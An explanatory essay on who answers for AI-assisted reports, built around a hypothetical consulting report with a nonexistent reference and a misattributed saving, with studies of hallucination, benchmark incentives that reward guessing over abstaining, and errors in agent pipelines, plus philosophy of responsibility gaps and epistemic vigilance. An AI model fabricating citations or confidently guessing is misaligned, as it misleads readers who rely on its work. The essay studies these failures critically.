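# Human responsibility for work produced with AI: accountability, epistemic vigilance and the role of steward

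## How AI-assisted work is made and where errors enter

AI-assisted work is text, analysis or software that a person or organisation releases as its own, although an AI system produced a substantive part of it. Examples include legal briefs, scientific papers and consultants' reports. By custom, the first person to answer for the work's reliability is the signatory, whose name or approval releases it to those who will rely on it. This custom developed when signatories or their juniors wrote the work themselves, so a reader who doubted a claim could usually find someone who had a reason for making it. But a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can produce claims that nobody ever had a reason to believe.

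In a hypothetical case, a hospital group hires a consulting firm to advise on whether to merge its laboratories. An analyst at the firm gives the job to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web, open documents and write files over many steps without further instruction. The agent produces a report with 40 references. The analyst tidies the report, a supervisor reads and signs it, and the firm sends it to the client. Reference 12 cites a journal article that does not exist. Reference 31 is a real government evaluation, but the report cites it for a 20 per cent saving that the evaluation did not find. Nobody at the firm notices either error.

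Similar cases have involved consulting firms. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. PwC published marketing reports containing AI fabrications, according to The Irish Times in *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). In November 2026, Accenture was accused of publishing research with up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*). These press accounts cover only cases that were caught, so they show that such reports get past large firms' reviewers but not how often this happens.

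### From commission to correction

The laboratory report begins when a client commissions it and poses the question. The firm, as employer, chooses the AI tool, the deadline and the hours for review. By then, the model's developer has done most of its part. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers pre-release tests on biological and cyber risk, automated AI research and alignment. Such results describe a model's behaviour across many tasks, but do not establish whether a particular source cited in the laboratory report, such as reference 12, exists.

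The analyst then writes the prompt, the instruction to the agent, and its wording already biases the result. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that a user who asks a model to "demonstrate" a conclusion fixed in advance creates the appearance of evidence. An analyst who asks for a report showing what a merger would save will probably get one that finds savings. Germani and Spitale prefer that the user supply the evidence or tell the system what kind of sources to retrieve, though they acknowledge that no prompt can rule out a false output.

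The agent then runs and delivers a draft, and human review starts. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023, when these tools were new. The workers said drafting was rarely the hard part. The effort went into what the paper calls "release work", which meant making a draft defensible before it reached a client. This included rebuilding the trail of sources when a reference failed and deciding which tasks to keep away from the AI. In small businesses, the person who did this work had often written the prompt as well. The consulting firm splits these roles between an analyst, who has seen the prompt and perhaps the agent's log, and a supervisor, who has seen only the finished document. The supervisor signs the document despite knowing less about how it was made.

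After release, the client relies on the report, and any correction may well start outside the firm. Sherman (2026) reports in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* that KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the firm had withdrawn it by June 2026, after UBS, the NHS and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. Those organisations could spot the errors because the claims were about them, an advantage that a hospital group reading about savings at other people's laboratories does not have.

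| Party | Stages | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before the commission | Test results over many tasks | How often the model errs or abstains; whether the product checks links and keeps a log |
| Employer (the firm) | Commission | The tool's track record, staff time | The tool, the hours for review, who signs |
| User (the analyst) | Prompt, agent run, first review | The prompt, the draft, the log if there is one | The question, the sources, the text |
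| Supervisor and signatory | Second review, signature, release | The finished report and whatever the analyst passes on | Whether the report goes out |
| Reader (the client) | Reliance, correction | The finished report | Their own decision; they can also complain |

In the laboratory case, one person both supervises the work and signs it. Elsewhere, a partner may sign work that a manager supervised, so the signatory is one step further from the draft.

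### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this stage produces errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. (A hallucination is a confident, plausible falsehood.) Any language model can also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and they show that the rate at which it generates errors is, up to small correction terms, at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. Misspellings are rare because spelling follows patterns that make valid and invalid words easy to classify. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and the proof implies, in a simplified setting, that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training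 text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

A language model easily learns the form of a reference (surnames, year, title, journal, page numbers) because it follows a regular pattern. But which surnames go with which title is a fact that may appear once in the training text, or never. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted reference to a work that does not exist.

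Later training removes many of these errors, but developers also choose between models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini despite an error rate above three quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who grade answers for training also often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so the training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right.

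Researchers disagree about whether language models must hallucinate. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a model only samples likely continuations and that nothing inside it separates true ones from false ones. On their view, its normal output is ungrounded text that happens to match the facts much of the time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. That evidence and GPT-5-mini's record seem to support OpenAI's narrow claim that hallucinations are avoidable. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*,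 reported a rate of only 4.2 per cent for an unreleased Google model on a November 2026 benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Whichever view is right, tone gives the supervisor little help in finding errors, because the sentence that rests on reference 12 reads just like those around it.

### Four kinds of error

Some errors in AI-assisted work are much harder to see than others. A source that does not exist is the easiest to detect, because anyone who looks for it will fail to find it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems of 2025 cited. They counted an address as hallucinated if it failed to open and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy from any date, a test that would also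 count a real page the archive never captured. Between 3 and 13 per cent of addresses met the test, depending on the system, which would mean about one to five in a list of 40. Such errors are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them revise their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1 per cent for each.

A fabricated citation can be partly real. The term covers both references to sources that do not exist and quotations that do not appear in the real sources cited. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) lists another hybrid from legal databases, in which a fictional case name is attached to the real citation of an unrelated case. Both big American legal databases have occasionally linked such a fake to the unrelated case, so a checker who only confirms that the link opens will miss the error.

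The fault in reference 31 is harder to find because the source is real but does not support the claim. Someone has to open the evaluation, find the passage and compare it with the claim. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) looked for this kind of failure in work much like the analyst's. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, they had four commercial research agents from 2025 write investment reports on large American companies, then used other language models to compare each claim with its cited page. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the claims could not be verified from their citations, though some may still have been true.

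A report can cite every source correctly and still draw a faulty inference. Suppose the laboratory report accurately cites a study of two city hospitals and concludes that a rural group would save as much. Checking each reference would not reveal the error, and it would take someone who knows laboratories to object. Haque and colleagues graded reports for quality using GPT-5, which they had first tested against human experts. Professional analysts at one firm scored 3.73 out of 4 for analytical depth, against 3.00 for the best agent. But on whether a report justified its assumptions, the professionals scored 1.91 and the best agent 2.00, so human reports are evidently not a gold standard on that measure.

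An omission leaves nothing on the page to check. The agent may have found a study in which merged laboratories returned urgent results late, and dropped it from the summary. Only a reader who already knew the study, or who went through the agent's log, would notice it was missing. Current models have trouble deciding what to keep. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard the group sets for its employees.

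An error's visibility has little to do with how much harm it does. Reference 12 might support a passing remark that the client never uses, while the missing study could reverse the advice.

### From short drafts to long runs

In 2023, the workers whom Abdulhamid and colleagues interviewed mostly used AI for drafts, which they steered and rewrote by hand. By late 2026, one prompt can start a whole project. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business, and it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. For another task, rebuilding a 1941 university course by the poet W. H. Auden, it ran separate critic agents on every word and fact-checking agents on the claims. Mollick's own cross-checks found no major errors. But when asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings that didn't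 take Auden's own remarks into account, and it did not detect the omission. Mollick concludes that the remaining weaknesses are no longer about simple errors. This is one user's trial of one model, but it fits the ordering above, in which omissions remain after the obvious faults are gone.

Many errors enter at intermediate steps that people don't check, such as when an agent extracts information from 201 sets of agendas. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines the steps inside three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In these systems, one agent searches, another turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. The paper compares this process to a game of telephone and tests each agent's sentences against only the material that agent had received.

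In Nvidia's AI-Q, snippets copied from a single page had a mistake rate of 3.8 per cent. The rate rose to 62.0 per cent when the searching agent summarised several documents at once, and was 70.8 per cent in the research notes. Many of these mistakes were lost or incomplete citations rather than false claims. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7 per cent arose at the orchestrator, and roughly 31 per cent of those were hallucinations. The study covers only 20 tasks, and its automated judge matched human labels 76 per cent of the time, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. The pattern is still believable, and it suggests how reference 31 could have gone wrong. The agent could have opened the right evaluation but lost the important sentence while condensing the text twice.

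Searching the web does not stop models from hallucinating either. The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends its argument to models that search. Rao and colleagues found that deep research agents hallucinated 10.7 per cent of the web addresses they gave, against 4.8 per cent for models with a simple search function. However, a single Google product supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did much better, at 3.5 per cent. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks every step from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the reliability of the source itself.

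So the supervisor signs a report whose production no person has followed from start to finish. When the client discovers the two bad references, it will want to know who is responsible for them: the analyst who delegated the work, the supervisor who signed it, the firm that set the hours for review, or the developer whose model wrote the text. Germani and Spitale divide responsibility among users, developers, institutions and societies, which may be right but does not settle who should answer to the hospital group. How much checking did each party owe before the report went out, and what do existing rules from courts, journals, regulators and professional bodies require of them?

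## What it means to be responsible for a text

In the laboratory case, different people are "responsible" in different senses of the word. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1968 distinction between responsibility as a role, as a cause, as a capacity and as liability. Later philosophers have revised his list. Five senses matter for a text that other people rely on.

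Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, and it rules out very few people. Anything that helps to bring about an outcome is causally responsible for it, even a power cut. The agent helped to cause the error by producing reference 12, but so did the developer's training, the analyst's prompt and the supervisor's approval.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, and these exist before anything goes wrong. The analyst must deliver a draft that its sources support, the supervisor must review it, and the firm must allow enough time for both. The developer also has duties, but it owes them to users in general and doesn't know about this hospital group.

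Someone who is answerable for a claim can be asked for the reasons behind it and owes a reply. The supervisor signed the report, so when the hospital group asks for the reasons behind the 20 per cent saving promised in it, the supervisor owes the reply, though the analyst is more likely to be able to give it. Nobody can explain why the report cites reference 12, because nobody had a reason for citing it.

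Being accountable means answering to a particular person or body that can impose consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote a definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum" that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The analyst is accountable to the firm, which can discipline or dismiss its staff. The hospital group can't do that, but it can take its business elsewhere, so the firm is accountable to the hospital group. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, points out that the right person to blame need not be the one who made the decision, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee.

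Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to bear a penalty. The hospital group's contract is with the firm, so the group would normally claim its losses from the firm, no matter who in the firm was careless. The supervisor might answer for the report while the firm's insurer pays for the losses.

Zeiser would add attributability, which depends on whose values a decision reflects. In Zeiser's example, Susan, a recruiter, uses a tool that ranks job applicants without really knowing how it weighs experience against other skills. Her final choice is less her own than it would have been without the tool, even if it contains no mistake. Similarly, if the agent drops the study on late urgent results from a report, the draft in effect puts money before speed, although neither the analyst nor the supervisor made that judgement. Both may have to answer for a report that does not reflect their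 values.

### Blame, control and knowledge

A person can be answerable for an error without deserving blame for it. Philosophers have traditionally held that blame requires control over what one did and knowledge of the relevant facts. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician could not see the hole or react in time, so Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

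The supervisor had control over the laboratory report, since it could not go out without the supervisor's signature, but did not know that reference 12 was false. Ignorance cannot always be an excuse, because supervisors could then avoid blame by checking nothing.

Philosophers deal with this problem by tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but most people blame the driver for the earlier choice to drink before driving. In general, someone who lacks control or knowledge when the harm occurs can still deserve blame if the lack results from an earlier choice, and if at that time the person had control and could foresee harm of this kind. The supervisor chose to rely on the draft without looking up its references. Nobody could have foreseen that reference 12 in particular would be false, but by 2026 anyone who uses these tools at work should know that they sometimes invent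 references. So the supervisor deserves blame for not checking, and that blame rests on the earlier choice to rely. (Writers on "meaningful human control" also speak of a tracing condition, but theirs is a demand on system design. Somewhere in the chain there must be a person who understands the system and is willing to take responsibility for it.)

According to *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), the most obvious reply to Matthias is that even if nobody could have predicted a particular failure, somebody chose to deploy a system that was predictably unpredictable. The paper also reports the usual response, that refusing to use such systems means giving up too much once they are useful and mostly safe. That response has force for a self-driving car, because nobody can review each turn before the car makes it. A report, however, can wait a week for review. The firm can use the agent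 and still look up 40 references before release, which is a much smaller burden than doing without the agent.

Tracing responsibility is harder when the supervisor does not know that an AI wrote the draft. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues note in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people who vet a text can give machine-written passages extra attention only if they know someone used a model. If the analyst did not disclose the AI's use, the supervisor never chose to rely on an AI, and more of the blame belongs to the analyst.

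It is also hard to apply when reliance grows slowly. Suppose the supervisor opened every reference in the first ten reports, found no errors, and then opened slightly fewer each month until, by the fiftieth report, they had stopped checking. No single reduction looks reckless, and each had some evidence to support it. The supervisor may never have chosen to take the risk at any particular moment. It may make more sense to blame the firm, which could have set a minimum number of references to open.

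Vallor and Vierkant doubt that control and knowledge deserve so much weight. They cite psychological research in which hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues affected people's choices, and they argue that people often do not know their real reasons for acting. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute how well these findings replicate. Following other philosophers, they justify blame by its effects on later conduct, because holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. On this view, it may be worth blaming a supervisor who had two free hours for the review, since the next report will probably get more attention. Blaming a supervisor whose firm allowed ten minutes would teach them little, except perhaps to avoid signing reports.

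### The argument for the signatory

The standard argument for holding the signatory accountable has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To be accountable for a text, one must be able to answer for it and to bear consequences if it is wrong.
2. AI systems can do neither.
3. Someone must be accountable for a text that others rely on.
4. The signatory chose to release the text.
5. So the signatory is accountable for it.

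Medical journals use part of this argument to decide who can be an author. Their international committee of editors requires authors to be accountable for all aspects of a work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, writing soon after the release of GPT-4, judged that language models could not meet this requirement, and they gave it as the reason why *Nature* and *Science* did not allow models as authors. (Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper but denies that an author has to.)

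The conclusion does not follow. The premises rule out the AI system and require that some person be responsible, but the analyst and the firm's managers also made choices that shaped the report. The argument needs a further step, perhaps that whoever offers a text to others as fit to rely on commits to answering for it. That is plausible, because the hospital group knows nothing about the prompt or the staffing and sees only that someone has approved the report. But making the signatory accountable in this way does not reduce anyone else's accountability.

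An accountable person must be able to answer, but it seems better to require only a general capacity to understand a complaint, look into it, reply and put things right. A supervisor who never opened reference 31 has that capacity, even though they cannot defend the 20 per cent figure. Taken literally, the requirement would let the supervisor escape accountability through ignorance. Zeiser treats this kind of case as negligence, since someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify a decision and still deserve blame.

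Some recent work sets a higher standard for responsibility than a signature. *Unowned Reasons*, a thesis on AI in public decisions, uses the term "answerability theater" for cases where signatures and procedures survive but nobody can defend the reasons. It argues that even a perfectly accurate AI-written rationale is democratically deficient if no one answers for it. *The decision no one authored* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a recruiter whom the firm can name but who did not do the evaluation. Neither work excuses the signatory. In both accounts, a firm can comply with a rule about signatures and still give its readers very little of what a signature used to guarantee.

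AI systems can produce text that looks like an answer. If the analyst asks the agent why it cited reference 12, it will probably give a reason. Vallor and Vierkant note that language models often make up explanations for their own mistakes, but say much the same about people, which weakens the contrast between the two. *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026) includes sincerity in its account of a morally adequate answer, and it is hard to see what would make the agent's explanation sincere.

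A better reason for excluding AI systems is that they cannot bear consequences. The agent has no fee to return and no licence to lose, and Vallor and Vierkant add that software lacks the moral and emotional experiences that make people vulnerable to blame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues against the exclusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to treat some AI systems like group agents, with a form of moral and legal responsibility of their own. Companies are group agents, but they have money and officers who can respond to a complaint. An AI system would need people to supply both, so the hospital group would still be dealing with people.

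The signatory usually chooses to release the work, but some signatories are freer to refuse than others. Matthias's conditions include a suitable set of alternatives, which a partner has if they can hold the report back for a week. A junior manager who must sign by five o'clock or lose the job hardly has any, and may become what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control.

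Matthias's account of ordinary machines helps show what a signatory accepts. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode. Fabricated references are more like the fire than the explosion, since people know that language models produce them. If the developer had sold the agent with a guarantee that it opened every reference, and it had not done so, that failure would be more like the explosion.

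### Must someone always be accountable?

Matthias gave the best-known reason for doubting that there is always someone to hold accountable. He argued that machines that learn while in use would cause harms for which nobody could justly be blamed. In one of his examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not predict what the system would learn, and the system's errors are not simply defects, because it improves by trial and error. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

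In a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers the easy solution of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects it because the machine is meant for places without an expert. A consulting firm has people who can read a government evaluation, so the laboratory report seems to fall outside the responsibility gap he describes. But Matthias also thinks that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, or because the machine has more information than its supervisor. Someone who signs a document that an agent has condensed from hundreds of sources is closer to that situation. If checking the work costs as much as doing it, the firm will be tempted to skip the check. Tracing still applies, though, because the firm chose to sell work that it could not afford to check.

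Santoni de Sio and Mecacci split the responsibility gap into four, which can occur separately.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the laboratory case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone takes reasonable care and a false claim still reaches the client |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The supervisor cannot tell a colleague why the report favours a merger |
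| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to citizens | A public hospital group closes a laboratory and can only point to the firm's report |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to carry them out | The analyst assumes that the supervisor checks references, and the supervisor assumes that the analyst did |

Danaher describes a European Commission report that identifies five gaps, including a compensation gap, in which nobody pays for the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that these gaps predate machine learning. Bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms to which many people contributed a little, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Gaps in culpability matter, they explain, because people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive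 compensation. In an ordinary consulting firm, the gap in active responsibility is probably the most common, and it can arise whenever two busy people each trust the other.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if responsibility traces back to some human, there is no gap. If it does not, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, so there is still no gap. The point about tracing works well for the laboratory report. The rest of the argument seems partly a dispute over words, since it still leaves nobody who meets the conditions for blame, and the only disagreement is whether to call that a gap. The hospital group would still have acted on bad advice and would still want an explanation.

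Tigard also argues that practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. People already answer for the unpredictable behaviour of their dogs, for example. Vallor and Vierkant partly agree but think Tigard may be too optimistic. In their view, these practices work because the parties are vulnerable to one another, and large organisations often separate their staff from the people they harm. In the laboratory case, for instance, the analyst will never meet a patient whose blood test came back late.

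Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real problem is an abundance of responsibility. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that type of harm. Kiener imagines a car crash caused jointly by an engineer's software and the owner's choice of tyres, and holds both people answerable for the whole crash. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, Kiener says that responsibility is not a pie, so adding people does not leave each with a smaller slice. Germani and Spitale likewise insist that distributing responsibility for AI outputs does not dilute it, although they do not think everyone bears it equally.

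On Kiener's view, the analyst, the supervisor, the firm's managers and perhaps the model's engineers each owe the hospital group an answer for their own part. But with so many people to ask, each can refer the question to somebody else. A signature is most useful here because it gives the client one person to approach first, who can then find out what the others did.

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can live with some of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI systems to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions, and people accept this if the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison comes close to begging the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for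 AI, as engineers do for bridges.

Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces a tragic choice, and leaving it to a machine might spare the doctor part of the burden. Danaher claims this only for some cases, and a reference list is surely not one of them, because a writer can look up whether an article exists without facing a tragic choice.

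So some harms have no one to blame, but the argument for the signatory requires only the weaker premise that when a firm offers a text for others to rely on, somebody is available to answer for it. A firm can always arrange that by naming a person, and if nobody will accept the role, it can withhold the report.

### Why credit is harder to earn than blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that carelessness is enough to earn someone blame for AI-assisted work, even if they contributed little skill or effort, whereas credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. An analyst who typed one prompt and forwarded the resulting report deserves blame if one of its references is false, but not much credit if the report is excellent. As workers move from writing to supervising machines that write, they expect "achievement gaps", meaning good work that no worker can claim as an achievement. The same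 workers may still be blamed for bad output.

The asymmetry between praise and blame is much older than AI. A night guard gets no praise for a quiet shift but plenty of blame for sleeping through a burglary. AI may make more professional work resemble the guard's.

Checking can take a lot of skill, so the asymmetry is also easy to overstate. A supervisor who opens reference 31, sees that the evaluation found no such saving and then tracks down the missing study on urgent results has shown good judgement. That supervisor deserves credit for the report's reliability, if not for its prose. Clever prompting is a weaker basis for credit. Germani and Spitale reject the idea that skilled prompting is a form of mastery. They think the idea is harmful because it draws effort away from the subject knowledge people need to evaluate the output.

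Even if supervisors deserve credit for catching errors, that credit is hard to give in practice because the finished report, which carries their names, shows only the errors they missed. A firm that wants supervisors to check carefully before signing probably has to keep a record of the errors they catch.

### A careful user who misses the error

Suppose the supervisor does everything one could reasonably ask. The supervisor opens all 40 references, compares each with the claim it is cited for, and deletes reference 12 and the false saving. A laboratory specialist then searches for evidence the agent might have left out. The specialist does not find the study on late urgent results, which appeared in a small regional journal under a misleading title. The hospital group merges its laboratories, and urgent results start to arrive late.

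The supervisor does not seem to deserve blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues' standard requires at least negligence, and tracing responsibility back to the supervisor's earlier choices reveals no carelessness, because it was reasonable to rely on the agent with these checks in place. The case resembles that of the technician and the Mars vehicle. But telling the hospital group that the matter has nothing to do with the supervisor would be a poor reply.

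Kiener's account explains why. It builds on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver is "strictly" answerable, meaning without fault, because drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents and this driver caused one. He owes it to the family to explain what happened and acknowledge his part, and he would wrong them again if he dismissed the death as bad luck. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For the supervisor, that would mean telling the hospital group what the firm checked, admitting that it missed the study, correcting the report and helping to limit the damage.

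David Shoemaker, among others, disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver has no judgement to reconsider. Kiener admits that the argument for strict answerability is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what people owe after such accidents. The case for strict answerability seems stronger for a signatory than for a driver, because the child's family never relied on the driver's word, whereas the supervisor invited the hospital group to rely on the report. Such an invitation plausibly includes a promise to respond if the report turns out to be wrong, whatever the cause.

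Nyholm, Lang and a co-author reach a similar position on opaque medical AI. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for. Vallor and Vierkant object that a similar, earlier proposal by Kiener does not fully address why it matters who bears responsibility. A signature partly meets this objection, because it establishes before release who will answer for the report, and the signer had the power to stop it.

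Strict answerability differs from strict liability, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful they were. A careful supervisor can escape blame by showing what they did. The firm might still have to compensate the hospital group, for example if its contract guaranteed a complete review of the evidence. The firm would then be liable and the supervisor answerable, although nobody was to blame.

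All this depends on whether the supervisor can show that the checks took place. Kiener allows that "I did my best" can be enough, but only when the facts are already clear. Without a record, such as a list of the passages compared and the searches made, the hospital group cannot tell a careful supervisor from one who signed without reading.

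## Epistemic vigilance and what changes when the source is an AI

The supervisor has much the same problem with the draft, because an invented reference looks just like a real one. People guard against misinformation from other people through epistemic vigilance, a set of capacities for judging both who is speaking and what they say. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) sets out the account that most later writers use.

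### Judging the speaker and the message

The account starts from a conflict of interest between speakers and listeners. A listener benefits from a message if it is true and relevant. A speaker benefits if it has the desired effect on the listener, and a falsehood can often do that just as well. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by misleading them whenever their interests diverged. Messages would become less useful, listeners would eventually ignore them, and speakers would have no reason to keep talking. Since people communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that they adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. They consider honest error a smaller problem than deception, because other people are mistaken about as often as the listener is.

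Vigilance toward the source means asking whether the informant has genuine information on the topic (competence) and intends to share it (benevolence). Both depend on the situation. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

Vigilance toward the content means noticing whether a claim fits with what one already believes. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind anyway, so this takes little extra effort. Suppose a listener believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy says that Gil is 22. Medical training takes many years, so the listener has to doubt either Lucy's claim or their own belief that Gil is a doctor.

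Listeners need both kinds of vigilance. If they judged only the source, they would accept every mistake an honest expert made. They could never learn from others that they were wrong if they judged only the content, because they would reject whatever contradicted their existing beliefs.

Some psychologists think people first accept what they hear and assess it afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught participants supposed Hopi vocabulary ("A Monishna is a star") and then signalled whether each statement was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to assess these statements because nothing followed from them. In a later experiment with statements that mattered more, such as one about whether Patrick is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared. If Sperber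 and colleagues are right, vigilance depends on how much the reader cares, and a busy supervisor may read a routine background section about as uncritically as those participants read the Hopi definitions.

### Distrust, scepticism and verification

Epistemic vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people pass close to strangers without worry because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. People can distrust a source with as little thought as they give to trusting one. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students to choose an adviser for each of 30 situations. Students who trusted people less were more likely to choose an AI, so their distrust of people may have led them to trust AI instead. A source can also influence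 people who have a low opinion of it. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models' advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much.

General scepticism is different again. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) uses two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much doubt it takes before the reader examines a claim. Becoming more sceptical changes only the criterion. If the supervisor rejected half of the 40 references at random, they would on average remove one of the two bad ones and 19 of the 38 good ones. To do better, the supervisor needs more sensitivity, which depends largely on knowing about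 laboratories.

Verification means testing a claim against something independent of the system that produced it. People use vigilance to decide which claims to test and to judge the results. A supervisor who opens reference 31 because a 20 per cent saving seems high has used both. A firm can also require staff to look up every reference, which would catch reference 12 even if nobody had suspected it.

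### Which cues fail with a language model

People rarely have time to verify what they are told, so they rely heavily on cues about the source. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge.

One such cue is sounding like an expert. A consultant who writes easily about turnaround times for blood tests has usually spent years around laboratories, so the vocabulary is some evidence of knowledge. A language model can produce the same vocabulary whether or not the content is right. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI answers that each bounce uses up energy, a student who remembers that energy is conserved will reject the answer at once. But a wrong answer can also cite the work-energy theorem and blame gravity for slowing the ball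 on its way up. Gravity returns that energy in full on the way down, so the loss must happen when the ball deforms against the floor. The student may know enough to work this out and still accept the answer because of its terminology.

Hesitation is a less clear case. A human expert who is unsure will often hedge or offer to check. Models can still give this cue, because developers can train them to express doubt or decline to answer, as GPT-5-mini often did on factual questions. But a model's hedging does not necessarily match its actual chance of error. In a long agent run, several rounds of summarising could also remove a doubt about reference 12 before it reached the supervisor.

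Reputation works as a check on people partly because others can trace a claim to whoever made it. AI developers have reputations too, and could lose customers if their models were unreliable, but those reputations depend on a very large number of answers, so one false reference in a laboratory report will hardly affect them. Kubsch also points out that a model's answer draws on more sources than it can name. Citations make part of the answer traceable, but they also need to be checked.

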